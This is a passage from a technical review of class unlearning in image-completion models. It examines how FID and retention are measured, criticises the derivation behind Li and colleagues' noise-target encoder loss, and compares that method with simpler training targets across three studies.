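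| Completions of lighthouse scenes | FID from real photographs | FID from the original model's outputs | FID from the retrained model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Retrained model | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Static | 64 | 49 | 25 |

Whether a forget-set FID of 25 is good or poor depends on the reference images. A higher FID counts as better forgetting when the reference is real photographs or the original model's outputs, so static easily gets the best score. If the reference is the retrained model's outputs, a lower FID is better and static gets the worst score.

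Li and colleagues define their formal goal relative to the original model's outputs, but they compute FID against real photographs. They justify the switch by assuming that a trained model restores images almost perfectly. The assumption is reasonable for the diffusion model, whose FIDs before unlearning were 12.2 and 14.6, but much less so for the masked autoencoder, whose FIDs were already high.

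### The gap to a retrained model

Tai and colleagues report how far each score lies from that of a retrained model:

ΔUA = | UA of the unlearned model − UA of the retrained model |

The PruneForget paper also judges FID by its gap from the retrained model's score, and smaller gaps are better. Because PruneForget shrinks the network, the paper shrinks the retrained model by the same amount. This practice fits the retraining standard and replaces a guess about the ideal score with a measurement. The retrained CIFAR-10 generators had an average unlearning accuracy of 98.39%, so a score of 100% overshoots the target. The classifier still assigned about 1.6% of their images to a class missing from their training data, because a generator asked for an unfamiliar class still produces an image, and occasionally it produces a cat that looks like a dog.

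Two models can have an FID gap of zero and still behave differently. Suppose real photographs have a mean of 3 on some feature, two models have means of 2 and 4, and all three distributions have the same spread. Each model then has an FID of 1 from the photographs, so the gap is zero, but the FID between the two models' outputs is 4. Measuring that distance would be a stricter test and requires no additional retraining.

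Few studies compare the unlearned model with a reference retrained without the forgotten class, because retraining takes so long. On CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 pixels square, Tai and colleagues needed 398,622 seconds, about four and a half days on one graphics processor, to retrain and shrink the reference. Each choice of forgotten class needs its own reference. For a 675-million-parameter ImageNet generator, they reported scores without a reference, so readers have to assume that 100% is ideal.

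Xuan and Li likewise consider retraining impractical for very large models. They instead require the unlearned model's outputs to differ from the original model's by at least some margin on the forget set and to stay within a margin of them on the retain set. A model that produced only static on the forget set would meet the first requirement.

### In-domain and cross-domain retention

Retention scores depend heavily on which retained classes the researcher tests. Zhang and colleagues built the UnlearnCanvas dataset to examine this in text-to-image models. They used a commercial photo editor to redraw photographs of 20 kinds of object, each in 60 artistic styles, so every picture has both an object label and a style label. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, on the dataset. The styles are so consistent that a classifier recognizes 98% of them in generated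 pictures, which avoids the problem with WikiArt.

If a model has forgotten Van Gogh's style, *in-domain retain accuracy* is the share of pictures in other styles whose style the classifier identifies correctly. *Cross-domain retain accuracy* is the share of pictures whose object it identifies correctly. If the model has forgotten dogs instead, the other objects are in-domain and the styles are cross-domain.

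The methods ESD and UCE both had an unlearning accuracy of about 98% for styles, but they differed in how much they retained. ESD kept 81% in-domain and 94% cross-domain accuracy, while UCE kept 60% and 48%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cross-domain accuracy is harder to keep than accuracy in the forgotten concept's own domain. Cross-domain accuracy was lower than in-domain accuracy in 14 of their 18 comparisons (nine methods, each forgetting styles and objects), so this is a tendency with clear exceptions, including ESD's results on styles.

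Another test was to forget a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. ESD had an unlearning accuracy of 91% on the combinations and still handled 84% of unrelated prompts correctly. But accuracy was only 5% for other objects in the same style and 15% for the same object in other styles. A test with only unrelated prompts would have missed nearly all of this damage. The equivalent for scenes would be a model that forgot forest creeks and could no longer generate most other creeks and forests.

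Retention also looks better on the concepts that a method protected. Cheng and colleagues examined SalUn, which trains on retained data during unlearning. It had the best average accuracy on UnlearnCanvas, 92.8% against 89.4% for their own method. They also tested the models on everyday captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, which SalUn's protection had not covered. FID was 37.3 before unlearning, but it worsened to 49.7 after SalUn and improved to 34.4 after their own method. They attribute the improvement to recovery from the harm done by fine-tuning on stylized pictures. That may be right, but the improved FID still means that the model's behavior on unrelated prompts had changed.

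### Telling a lost class from a damaged model

For scene completion, four measurements would distinguish a model that has forgotten only the chosen classes from one with wider damage. Each table entry is the change from the original model's score.

| Measurement | Lost only the chosen classes | Damaged everywhere | Damaged outside the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten-class rate on the forget set | falls | falls | falls |
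| FID and classifier accuracy on the retain set | steady | worse | steady |
| The same on a sample of untouched classes | steady | worse | worse |
| The same on the classes most like the forgotten ones | steady | worse | worse |

The standard Places-365 test leaves out the last two rows, so it can't distinguish the first column from the last. The closest classes need their own row because averaging over a random sample would hide their losses.

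A fifth measurement, the FID between completions of forgotten scenes and photographs of other scenes, would help distinguish static from plausible but wrong pictures. Anyone applying the retraining standard needs this measurement, but an operator who only wants the class removed can skip it.

These measurements require the same reference photographs, software and number of generated pictures before and after unlearning, with thousands of pictures for each FID. If retraining the full-size generator is impractical, researchers could retrain a smaller one on the same classes to estimate roughly how far the forgotten-class rate should fall.

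## Training the encoder to treat forgotten scenes as noise

Li and colleagues make an image-to-image model forget scenes by retraining its encoder and leaving its decoder unchanged. The retrained encoder should produce the same internal vectors as before for retained scenes. For forgotten scenes, it should produce vectors like those the original encoder computes from Gaussian noise, so that the decoder fills the missing part of the image with noise.

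The researchers know which set each training photograph came from and choose the target to match. Palette gets no class label, so its encoder has to tell the scenes apart by what surrounds the hole. This is feasible for many scenes because the openness of the view, the roughness of its textures and how far the ground recedes reveal much of the category. A desert and a pantry differ in all three, so they can be told apart without identifying any objects. Training adjusts the encoder's weights until the two groups of surroundings produce different vectors, using whatever cues separate them and no separate classifier.

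### An objective without a limit

Let P_f be the distribution of pictures that the original model makes from forgotten scenes, and Q_f the distribution that the unlearned model makes from them. P_r and Q_r are the same for retained scenes. Li and colleagues' two aims combine into one quantity to minimize:

KL(P_r ‖ Q_r) − α · KL(P_f ‖ Q_f)

The positive number α sets the weight on forgetting and has nothing to do with the αₜ in the sampling formula. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a list of possible outcomes is

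KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

The first term reaches its best value, zero, when retained scenes come out as they did before, but the second term has no best value because the divergence is infinite if Q never produces something that P sometimes does.

Suppose the original model completes a certain coast with a lighthouse 70% of the time, a headland 20% and open sea 10%. A changed model that never draws open sea, but keeps the other two in proportion, draws a lighthouse 78% of the time. The sum then contains 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0), which is infinite, so by this measure the changed model is infinitely far from the original, even though it draws a lighthouse more often than before.

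Li and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no single output is the farthest from the original. Their concern is practical, since a loss that can grow without bound makes training unstable. The lighthouse example also shows that the divergence can be infinite even when the model has forgotten nothing.

### Gaussian noise as the target

To get a finite target, Li and colleagues consider only outputs that have the same mean and covariance as the forgotten photographs. They take the mean to be zero, because networks usually subtract the average from their input images. Their lemma is that within this group the Gaussian distribution is the farthest from the forgotten photographs:

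KL(P_f ‖ Q_f) ≤ KL(P_f ‖ N(0, Σ))

N(0, Σ) is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. P_f now stands for both the real photographs and the original model's outputs, which are assumed to have nearly the same distribution. Feng and colleagues repeat the lemma and build on it, and both papers cite a textbook on information theory as its source.

The lemma is false as stated. Suppose each picture has a single pixel, and the forgotten pictures follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The right side is then the divergence of a distribution from itself, which is zero, so the lemma implies that no permitted output can differ from the forgotten pictures. But a uniform distribution between −√3 and √3 (about ±1.73) also has mean 0 and variance 1. About 8% of the Gaussian's draws fall outside that interval, where the uniform distribution has no probability,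 so the divergence is infinite. Gaussian noise is the worst possible target in this example because the model was already producing it.

The inequality also fails for any other distribution of forgotten photographs whose divergence from the Gaussian is finite. A generator can output only pictures from a short fixed list, chosen to have the right mean and covariance. The forgotten photographs' divergence from this generator's output is infinite, because almost none of them are on the list. If their divergence from the Gaussian is also infinite, the inequality holds, but the Gaussian only ties with countless other distributions.

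The true theorem behind the lemma concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. Of all distributions with mean zero and covariance Σ, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Writing h for entropy, any distribution Q in the group satisfies

KL(Q ‖ N(0, Σ)) = h(N(0, Σ)) − h(Q)

If we replace Q with the forgotten photographs, the left side becomes the right side of the lemma. It measures how far the photographs fall short of maximum entropy, and we can't infer from it how far some other target would be from them.

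The theorem does support a choice under ignorance. A forecaster who knows only the mean and covariance of a quantity announces a distribution Q, sees the outcome, and loses −log Q(outcome). *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) explains that the maximum-entropy distribution minimizes her worst-case expected loss and is an "equalizer" strategy. For the Gaussian, this means her expected loss is the same whichever distribution with that mean and covariance is the true one. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* summarizes this result as "maximum entropy is robust Bayes".

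The forecaster's expected loss equals h(P) + KL(P ‖ Q), where P is the true distribution, so for a given P, a larger loss means a larger divergence. She picks the Gaussian to keep the divergence from getting too large, whereas Li and colleagues pick it to maximize the divergence.

What survives of the argument is more modest. With noise as the target, the objective becomes

KL(P_r ‖ Q_r) + α · KL(N(0, Σ) ‖ Q_f)

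Both terms are now distances to minimize, and neither can fall below zero, which removes the instability. Any other fixed target would remove it equally well, including uniform noise, a gray square or photographs of kitchens, so the choice of Gaussian noise has to be justified by experiments.

Feng and colleagues consider filling the hole with plausible background instead of noise. They object that training toward such pictures only confuses what the model has learned, which they regard as superficial unlearning. In their experience, noise has a more pronounced effect. Varshney and Torra reject noise because a retrained model would not produce it.

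One can also keep the divergence finite without choosing a target picture. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, keep the model as close as possible to the original while requiring its divergence from the unwanted distribution to be at least a chosen threshold. In the version that needs only sample images of the unwanted content, the solution is the original distribution minus a multiple of the unwanted one, rescaled to sum to 1.

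For example, if 10% of a generator's pictures are lighthouses, the divergence of lighthouse pictures from its output is log 10, or about 2.3. A threshold of log 50, about 3.9, reduces the lighthouses to 2%, and the other pictures make up the difference in their old proportions. This solution doesn't require the generator to produce static. Khalafi and colleagues tested the approach on a text-to-image model, so it is less clear how well it would work for filling holes in photographs.

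### Which noise

Even if the lemma were true, Li and colleagues' noise would not be the noise it requires. A color picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 values, so the covariance matrix Σ has about 39 billion entries and takes up about 144 gigabytes. Li and colleagues looked instead at three collections of tiny pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST) and grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most of the off-diagonal entries were close to zero, so Li and colleagues set them all to zero, and they set the diagonal to 1 because the images are normalized. This makes Σ the identity matrix, under which every pixel varies independently of the others.

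In a photograph, neighboring pixels in a patch of sky have almost the same color. Even if most entries of the covariance matrix are small, the few large ones can hold the structure of the picture. Gaussian noise with the true covariance of photographs would keep those correlations and look like soft blotches of color. With an identity covariance matrix, the pixels are uncorrelated and the noise looks like television static.

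This also undercuts Li and colleagues' privacy argument for the target. They suggest that outputs with the mean and covariance of the forgotten photographs would be statistically hard to trace to the forget set, but independent pixels don't have that covariance. In any case, a square of static in the middle of an intact coast is easy to recognize as a forgotten scene. They expect the exact covariance matrix to produce even worse pictures on the forget set, and plan to look for a compact approximation to it. But noise with the correct covariance resembles photographs more than plain static does, so the pictures could just as well improve.

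In their one experiment on the type of noise, the researchers ran unlearning on the VQ-GAN and the masked autoencoder once with Gaussian noise and once with uniform noise between −1 and 1, then generated 500 images for each set. Gaussian noise generally produced more forgetting on all three of their measures, which they interpreted as consistent with the lemma. But the uniform noise had a variance of 1/3 and the Gaussian noise had a variance of 1, so the experiment changed both the strength and the shape of the noise. Uniform noise between −√3 and √3 would have made the comparison fair by matching the Gaussian's variance. They did not include the diffusion model in this experiment.

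### From divergence to distances between encodings

No one can directly compute a divergence between distributions over 196,608 values, so the objective still needs a form that a training program can use. Li and colleagues get there through *mutual information*. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero when the two are independent. In place of the divergences, they maximize

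I(Y_r; Ŷ_r) + α · I(n; Ŷ_f)

Here Y_r is a retained photograph and Ŷ_r is the unlearned model's completion of it. Ŷ_f is the completion of a forgotten scene, and n is a picture made of Gaussian noise.

They argue that this leads to the same optimum as the divergences, but high mutual information doesn't imply low divergence, or vice versa. A photographic negative has as much mutual information with a photograph as a perfect copy does, although it looks different. Conversely, two unrelated photographs of kitchens come from the same distribution, so the divergence is zero, but they have no mutual information.

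The next step is a theorem that links mutual information to distances between encodings. Take K scenes, and let dᵢ be the distance between the vectors that the new and original encoders produce for scene i. Let Rᵢⱼ be the dot product of the original encoder's vectors for scenes i and j. If all vectors have length 1, then

I(Y_r; Ŷ_r) ≥ log K − E[ (1/K) Σᵢ log( e^(dᵢ²/2 − 1) · Σⱼ e^(dⱼ + Rᵢⱼ) ) ]

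The formula comes from a matching game. Someone gets one photograph and K completions, and has to pick the completion that belongs to the photograph. The better this can be done, the more information the completions must carry. The game scores each candidate by the dot product of its vector with the photograph's. For vectors u and v of length 1,

u · v = 1 − ‖u − v‖² / 2

so the right candidate scores 1 − dᵢ²/2, while wrong candidate j scores at most Rᵢⱼ + dⱼ. Shrinking the distances raises the right score and lowers the limit on the wrong ones, and the bound on mutual information goes up.

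However, the bound on mutual information is at most 1 nat, or about 1.4 bits, even if all the distances are zero. The limit holds because the average dot product over all pairs in a set of unit vectors, counting each vector with itself, is never negative. Telling fifty equally common classes apart takes 5.6 bits, so the theorem can't guarantee that a completion shows even the right kind of scene.

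The forgetting half has a worse problem because training can't change the mutual information between the completion of a forgotten scene and the noise n. The training program draws n afresh at every step and never passes it to the encoder being trained, so the completion is independent of n and their mutual information is zero whatever the weights are. Training may still raise the lower bound on this quantity.

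The theorem also rests on assumptions that don't fit the task:

- The original model must restore every picture exactly. That is much stronger than producing pictures with the right distribution, and Saharia and colleagues designed Palette for problems in which many completions suit the same input. For the noise pictures it is impossible, since static around a hole carries no information about the static that was inside it.
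- All encodings must have length 1. Li and colleagues include no step in their published algorithm that rescales the vectors.
- The encoder must undo the decoder, so that encoding a decoded vector gives the same vector back.

Retained scenes can be explained more simply, without this derivation. If the new encoder gives the same vectors as the old one, the unchanged decoder gives the same output, and small differences between vectors should usually mean small differences between pictures. For forgotten scenes, the same reasoning predicts whatever the original model produces from static, which may not be Gaussian noise. The method's results are much stronger than its derivation. In the published samples, the holes in forgotten scenes fill with something close to noise, and retained scenes change little.

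### The training loop

The final loss for the VQ-GAN and the masked autoencoder is

‖E(x_r) − E₀(x_r)‖ + α · ‖E(x_f) − E₀(x_n)‖

E₀ is the original encoder and E is the one in training. The inputs x_r, x_f and x_n are a retained photograph, a forgotten photograph and a picture of Gaussian noise, all with the same part cut out. Training goes as follows:

1. Copy the original model, and freeze everything except the copy's encoder.
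2. Draw a batch of retained photographs, an equal number of forgotten ones and as many noise pictures.
3. Run the copy's encoder on the photographs, and the original encoder on the retained photographs and the noise.
4. Compute the loss, and adjust the copy's encoder slightly to reduce it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new photographs and new noise.

No decoder runs during training, which saves computation and memory. The finished model therefore still contains the original decoder, including everything it learned about lighthouses.

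At the first step, the retained term is zero because the copy is identical to the original, so only the forgetting term changes the weights. As the weights change, the vectors for retained scenes drift, and the retained term pulls them back. Li and colleagues call this an L2 loss, but their formula uses the distance rather than its square, so the pull is equally strong however small the drift. With α at 0.25, moving a retained vector slightly away from its target raises the loss four times as much as moving a forgotten vector the same distance toward its target lowers it.

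The encoder can't match the vector of any particular noise picture, because it never receives that picture. To see where it ends up, it is easier to square the distance. Let v be the encoder's output for one forgotten scene, Z the original encoder's vector for a random noise picture and m the average of Z. Then

E ‖v − Z‖² = ‖v − m‖² + E ‖Z − m‖²

Only the first term depends on v, so the best output is m, the average vector for noise. If the distance isn't squared, the best output is the point with the smallest average distance to the noise vectors. Either way, training pulls the forgotten scenes toward one central vector. It doesn't teach the encoder to reproduce the whole spread of noise vectors, as matching a distribution would require.

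### The diffusion version

Of the two pictures that Palette's network receives at every step, the cropped photograph and the noisy picture, Li and colleagues replace only the noisy one with pure noise. Writing ỹ for the noisy version of a photograph and γ for the noise level, the loss is the average, over photographs, noise and noise levels, of

‖E(x_r, ỹ_r, γ) − E₀(x_r, ỹ_r, γ)‖ + α · ‖E(x_f, ỹ_f, γ) − E₀(x_f, n, γ)‖

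The two encoders therefore receive the following inputs:

| Scene | Encoder | Cropped photograph | Noisy picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | in training | x_r | ỹ_r |
| Retained | original | x_r | ỹ_r |
| Forgotten | in training | x_f | ỹ_f |
| Forgotten | original | x_f | pure noise n |

Li and colleagues describe this as the same principle as before, but the targets differ. The original encoder gets only static for the VQ-GAN, while for the diffusion model it still gets the sea, the rocks and the corner of the cottage. The target vector can therefore keep everything the original encoder computes from the surroundings, including whatever marks the scene as one with a lighthouse, but it loses the connection to the noisy picture.

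That might be enough because generation works by estimating the particular noise in a picture and subtracting part of it. At the start of generation, ỹ_f is almost pure noise, so replacing it with n changes the particular noise but not the surroundings or the general look of the noisy picture. If training pulls the encoder toward an average over all possible n, its vectors no longer carry information about the noise that is actually there. The decoder then can't estimate that noise, so it stays in the hole. This is an inference from the loss that Li and colleagues did not test, but it fits the noisy squares in their samples.

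The exact pattern of static is fine detail, which can reach the decoder through the skip connections, so this effect depends on the loss covering every stage of the U-Net. When the stages are joined into one vector, the fine grids probably dominate the distance because they have far more positions. A 256×256 grid has 65,536 positions and an 8×8 grid has 64, while the number of values per position grows by a much smaller factor toward the bottom.

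The theorem doesn't cover this version. It requires a network to reconstruct its input in one pass, but a diffusion network outputs an estimate of noise in each pass. Its encoder also can't be the inverse of its decoder in the sense the theorem requires.

For diffusion models there was a shorter route from divergence to distance, and Li and colleagues mention in passing that these models are an exception to the rule that the divergence is impractical to compute. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) writes generation as a chain of steps, each with its own probability distribution. In the sampler of Ho and colleagues, each step before the last is Gaussian, with a mean μ that depends on the network's noise estimate and a fixed variance σ². For two networks that start a step from the same noisy picture, the divergence is

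KL = ‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²)

The means differ only because the noise estimates differ, so the squared difference between the two estimates equals the divergence up to a known factor. A loss on the estimates would have needed no mutual information or assumptions about encoders, but it would have required running the decoder at every training step, which the encoder loss avoids.

### Settings and cost

Li and colleagues used these settings:

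| | Diffusion model | VQ-GAN and masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on forgetting, α | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 5 |
| Optimizer | Adam | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size per graphics processor | 8 | 16 |
| Hardware | 8 NVIDIA A10G processors | 4 NVIDIA A10G processors |
| Time | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |

The value of 0.25 for α was chosen after testing seven values on the VQ-GAN and the masked autoencoder, and was also used for the diffusion model. The diffusion model has a different loss and its encoder receives different input, so there is no particular reason to expect 0.25 to be the best value for it.

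The diffusion run processed 1.5 million images, counting repeats, while training a single Palette model took about 700 times as many. The run used 12 processor-hours, so an operator could realistically repeat it with several values of α or several choices of classes.

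## How the noise method compares with simpler training targets

Li and colleagues' method gives the encoder an indirect target, the vectors that the original encoder computes from noise. To see whether something simpler would do, Li and colleagues also tried four alternatives that other researchers had designed for other tasks. Each asks something different of the network when the photograph comes from the forget set:

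| Target | Name in the paper | Forgetting part of the diffusion loss | Part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised loss | Max Loss | −α · ‖f(x_f, ỹ_f, γ) − ε‖ | whole network |
| Noise as the picture | Noisy Label | α · ‖f(x_f, n, γ) − ε‖ | whole network |
| Retained photograph as the picture | Retain Label | α · ‖f(x_f, ỹ_r, γ) − ε‖ | whole network |
| Raw-noise encodings | Random Encoder | α · ‖E(x_f, ỹ_f, γ) − n‖ | encoder |

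Here f is the whole network and E is its encoder. The cropped photograph x_f comes from the forget set, ỹ_f and ỹ_r are noisy versions of a forgotten and a retained photograph, n is fresh Gaussian noise, and ε is the noise that the network should estimate. Like the noise method, the raw-noise encodings target protects retained scenes by holding their vectors in place. The other three targets use the ordinary diffusion loss on retained photographs.

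### How each target can go wrong

**Raised loss** rewards a bad noise estimate without specifying which one, and there is always a worse estimate for the network to move toward. In a picture with 196,608 values, the noise ε has a length of about 443. A network that always estimates zero is off by 443, one that returns −ε is off by 887, and one that returns −9ε is off by 4,434.

The damage is also hard to confine to forgotten scenes. In the noisiest steps, the picture is nearly all static, so the correct noise estimate is close to the noisy picture, whatever the scene. A network that gets worse at this estimate on coasts will probably get somewhat worse on kitchens too. With α at 0.25, an equal rise in error on both sets raises the total loss, which should limit the harm. But generation repeats the estimate at every step, and small errors can build up.

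**Noise as the picture** aims for the same static as the noise method. Li and colleagues explain in words that n replaces the photograph. If training then adds noise to n in the usual way, the network receives √γ · n + √(1 − γ) · ε, and its best estimate of ε is √(1 − γ) times that input. Putting this estimate into the sampling formula, with the common choice σₜ = √βₜ, gives

yₜ₋₁ = √(1 − βₜ) · yₜ + √βₜ · (fresh noise)

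This is the formula for adding noise, so generation produces only static. The printed loss differs slightly because it replaces the whole noisy picture with n. The input then contains no information about ε, so the best estimate is zero, the sampler removes no noise, and the hole remains full of static, as before.

The weakness may come from the training inputs. For forgotten scenes, the network trains only on static. If the early steps of generation still start to form a tower, the network has to continue from a noisy tower, which the forgetting part of the loss never covered. The noise method covers this case because its encoder trains on noisy versions of the forgotten photographs.

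One simpler target is a retained photograph. For example, this method pairs the surroundings of a lighthouse with a noisy photograph of a kitchen and trains the network to remove the noise from the kitchen. A network that learned this perfectly would fill the hole with part of a random retained photograph, such as kitchen tiles in the middle of the sea. However, the network may learn to pay less attention to surroundings in general, which would spoil retained scenes too.

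**Raw-noise encodings** is the approach most similar to the noise method, but its target is a vector of random numbers rather than an encoder's output. These vectors average to zero, so training pushes the encoder to return roughly zero for every forgotten scene. The decoder has not been trained on such vectors, so its output is unpredictable.

### Results for the diffusion model

Li and colleagues ran all five methods on Places-365. Each cell gives the retain-set score, then the forget-set score. Good unlearning keeps FID low and CLIP similarity high on the retain set, and does the reverse on the forget set.

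| Method | FID, 128-pixel hole | CLIP, 128-pixel hole | FID, 64-pixel hole | CLIP, 64-pixel hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.2 / 14.6 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 7.8 / 6.0 | 0.93 / 0.96 |
| Noise method | 13.4 / 107.9 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 8.2 / 39.8 | 0.93 / 0.88 |
| Retained photograph as the picture | 23.1 / 104.7 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 8.5 / 35.1 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| Raised loss | 34.1 / 45.7 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 11.9 / 15.4 | 0.88 / 0.93 |
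| Noise as the picture | 14.7 / 36.9 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 19.6 / 18.5 | 0.87 / 0.91 |
| Raw-noise encodings | 15.3 / 30.6 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 15.3 / 11.6 | 0.86 / 0.94 |

The noise method performs best with both holes. The only other target that comes close is the retained photograph, which produces about as much forgetting but nearly doubles the retain-set FID with the larger hole. With the smaller hole, the two methods have almost the same FID.

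The noise method should produce static and the retained photograph misplaced scenery, yet their forget-set CLIP similarity is the same and their FIDs are within about 3% of each other. Their inception scores differ a little more, at 10.3 for the noise method and 12.3 for the retained photograph. An operator who cares what appears in the hole would have to look at the pictures.

Raising the loss damages output on retained and forgotten scenes about equally. The model's inception score fell from 19.3 to 12.8 on retained scenes and from 23.1 to 17.1 on forgotten ones, so this target mostly made the model worse at completing pictures in general.

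With the larger hole, two simpler targets, noise as the picture and raw-noise encodings, seem to do little harm to the retained scenes but also cause little forgetting. With the smaller hole, neither target degrades the forgotten scenes more than the retained ones. Noise as the picture raised FID by about 12 on both sets, and raw-noise encodings raised it by 7.5 on the retained scenes and 5.6 on the forgotten ones.

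Li and colleagues report results for only one random choice of classes and give no spread over repeated runs. The difference between forget-set FIDs of 107.9 and 104.7 could easily be due to chance. The difference on the retain set, 13.4 against 23.1, is more convincing, though a second draw of classes would have helped. They also had no retrained model for comparison, so the table can't show how high a forget-set FID should be.

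The methods also differ in more than their training targets. The noise method freezes the decoder and holds the retained vectors in place, while three of the alternatives train the whole network and protect retained scenes with the ordinary loss. Some of the noise method's advantage on the retain set may come from these precautions. Testing noise as the target picture with a frozen decoder would have helped separate their effect from that of the target.

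### The ranking on other models

On the VQ-GAN and the masked autoencoder, which Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet, the order changes. These are the FIDs for the larger hole, again with the retain set first:

| Method | VQ-GAN | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.4 / 14.4 | 56.7 / 84.1 |
| Noise method | 15.0 / 83.4 | 59.9 / 153.0 |
| Retained photograph as the picture | 21.8 / 23.3 | 72.8 / 145.3 |
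| Raised loss | 16.9 / 115.2 | 75.8 / 112.6 |
| Noise as the picture | 14.8 / 79.5 | 60.4 / 136.5 |
| Raw-noise encodings | 14.7 / 72.8 | 58.1 / 146.4 |

Raised loss is very destructive on the diffusion model, but it produces the most forgetting on the VQ-GAN. Its forget-set CLIP similarity there is also the lowest, at 0.55 compared with 0.60 for the noise method, and its retain-set FID is only 1.9 higher. With the smaller hole, its forget-set FID is 39.9, compared with 22.0 for the noise method. Someone who cared mainly about removal could reasonably choose raised loss for the VQ-GAN.

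Training toward a retained photograph is the strongest alternative to noise on the diffusion model, but it makes the VQ-GAN forget almost nothing. This may be because the VQ-GAN's loss comes from a discriminator, a second network that classifies pictures as real or generated, and not from a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the completed picture with the retained photograph. A well-drawn lighthouse can still be classified as real, so the loss does little to stop the model from drawing one.

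For the masked autoencoder, the printed formula for this target has noise where the text describes a retained photograph. If the formula were right, this method would be the same as using noise as the picture, and the difference between their retain-set FIDs (72.8 and 60.4) would come only from run-to-run variation. The formula is probably a misprint, but the scores can't confirm this without repeated runs.

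The noise method's advantage over raw-noise encodings is small on the masked autoencoder and moderate on the VQ-GAN. The best argument for it is consistency, since it was not the worst choice on any of the three models, while each alternative did badly on at least one of them or achieved less forgetting.

### Two later comparisons

Varshney and Torra re-ran the noise method and every alternative except the retained photograph. They measured FID against the original model's outputs instead of real photographs, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, but the pattern is similar. On the diffusion model with the larger hole, the noise method scored 17.8 on the retain set and 113.7 on the forget set. Raised loss had the next-highest forget-set score, 55.4, and scored 44.0 on the retain set. On the VQ-GAN, raised loss again had the highest forget-set score, 138.8,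 compared with 82.9 for the noise method.

Raw-noise encodings caused a good deal of forgetting on the VQ-GAN in the original experiment but little in the re-run, where the forget-set FID of 14.5 was almost the same as the retain-set FID of 14.3. Varshney and Torra also found that the noise method did the most damage to untouched classes on the diffusion model, which measurements on the retain set don't show.

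Feng and colleagues compared the noise method with all the alternatives except raw-noise encodings, and got a different order:

| Method | Diffusion model, FID | VQ-GAN, FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5 / 82.1 | 18.2 / 21.8 |
| Noise method | 98.8 / 149.2 | 37.9 / 103.2 |
| Retained photograph as the picture | 89.2 / 86.1 | 46.3 / 106.0 |
| Raised loss | 108.7 / 95.9 | 43.9 / 23.5 |
| Noise as the picture | 121.6 / 126.0 | 47.0 / 93.6 |

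Li and colleagues found that using a retained photograph as the target worked on the diffusion model and failed on the VQ-GAN. Feng and colleagues found the reverse. On the VQ-GAN, raising the loss produced the strongest forgetting in the first study and the weakest in the second. Any explanation of why a target suits a particular model, including the one about the discriminator, is therefore tentative.

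The experiments differ in more than the random classes. Feng and colleagues report an FID of about 82 for the original diffusion model, while Li and colleagues report 12 to 15. CLIP similarity is nearly the same in both papers (about 0.9), so the completed pictures are probably of similar quality, and the FID gap may arise because Feng and colleagues used far fewer pictures to compute it. They also describe the noise method as the "noise as the picture" method with an added loss on the retain set. Li and colleagues define both methods differently, so methods with the same name may not have used the same loss.

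In all three papers, the noise method gave the diffusion model a wider gap between forget-set and retain-set FID than any of the simpler targets did. The evidence for the VQ-GAN is much less settled.

### Few or no retained photographs

The noise method both retains and forgets less well when a proxy retain set replaces the real one. For the diffusion model with the larger hole, Li and colleagues report an FID of 17.9 on the retain set and 75.5 on the forget set, with CLIP similarities of 0.83 and 0.74 respectively. Unlearning raised the retain-set FID by 5.7 with the proxies, compared with 1.2 with the real photographs, though Li and colleagues call the drop in performance slight.

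The weaker forgetting is more surprising, because the forget set hasn't changed. It is probably because the proxies come from 265 classes, many of which closely resemble the forgotten ones. If the model has to forget ponds and the proxy set contains many images of lakes, preserving its ability to generate lakes will also preserve some of its ability to generate ponds. The real retain set has only fifty classes, and fewer of them resemble the forgotten ones.

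The same effect appears with the smaller hole (FIDs of 11.2 and 29.0) and in the other models, the VQ-GAN (17.6 and 69.7) and the masked autoencoder (61.1 and 133.8). Feng and colleagues saw almost no loss with their own constrained method. Its retain-set FID on the diffusion model was 95.4 with only real retain photographs and 96.6 with only proxies.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the operator has only a few real photographs of each retained class. They cut the number from 100 to 50, 25, 20, 10, 5 and 1. They report only a small loss of quality even with one photograph per class.

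One photograph per class can be enough because the loss trains the encoder to reproduce every number in that photograph's original vector, which constrains the weights far more than a class label would. The frozen decoder also helps. But the test covered only the VQ-GAN and the masked autoencoder, with ImageNet classes. One photograph of a kitchen may represent other kitchens less well than one of a goldfish represents other goldfish, and nobody has shown that one photograph per class is enough for the diffusion model.

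### The weight on forgetting

Li and colleagues tested α, the weight on forgetting, with the larger hole. They measured FID on 500 pictures per set, which makes all the scores high:

| α | VQ-GAN, retain / forget | Masked autoencoder, retain / forget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.8 / 101.2 | 113.6 / 179.0 |
| 0.05 | 91.6 / 169.4 | 113.2 / 198.6 |
| 0.1 | 92.0 / 179.5 | 113.9 / 205.1 |
| 0.2 | 91.7 / 181.3 | 116.7 / 211.5 |
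| 0.25 | 92.7 / 183.4 | 115.9 / 213.0 |
| 0.5 | 92.2 / 182.2 | 116.3 / 213.4 |
| 1 | 94.7 / 184.6 | 116.7 / 213.0 |

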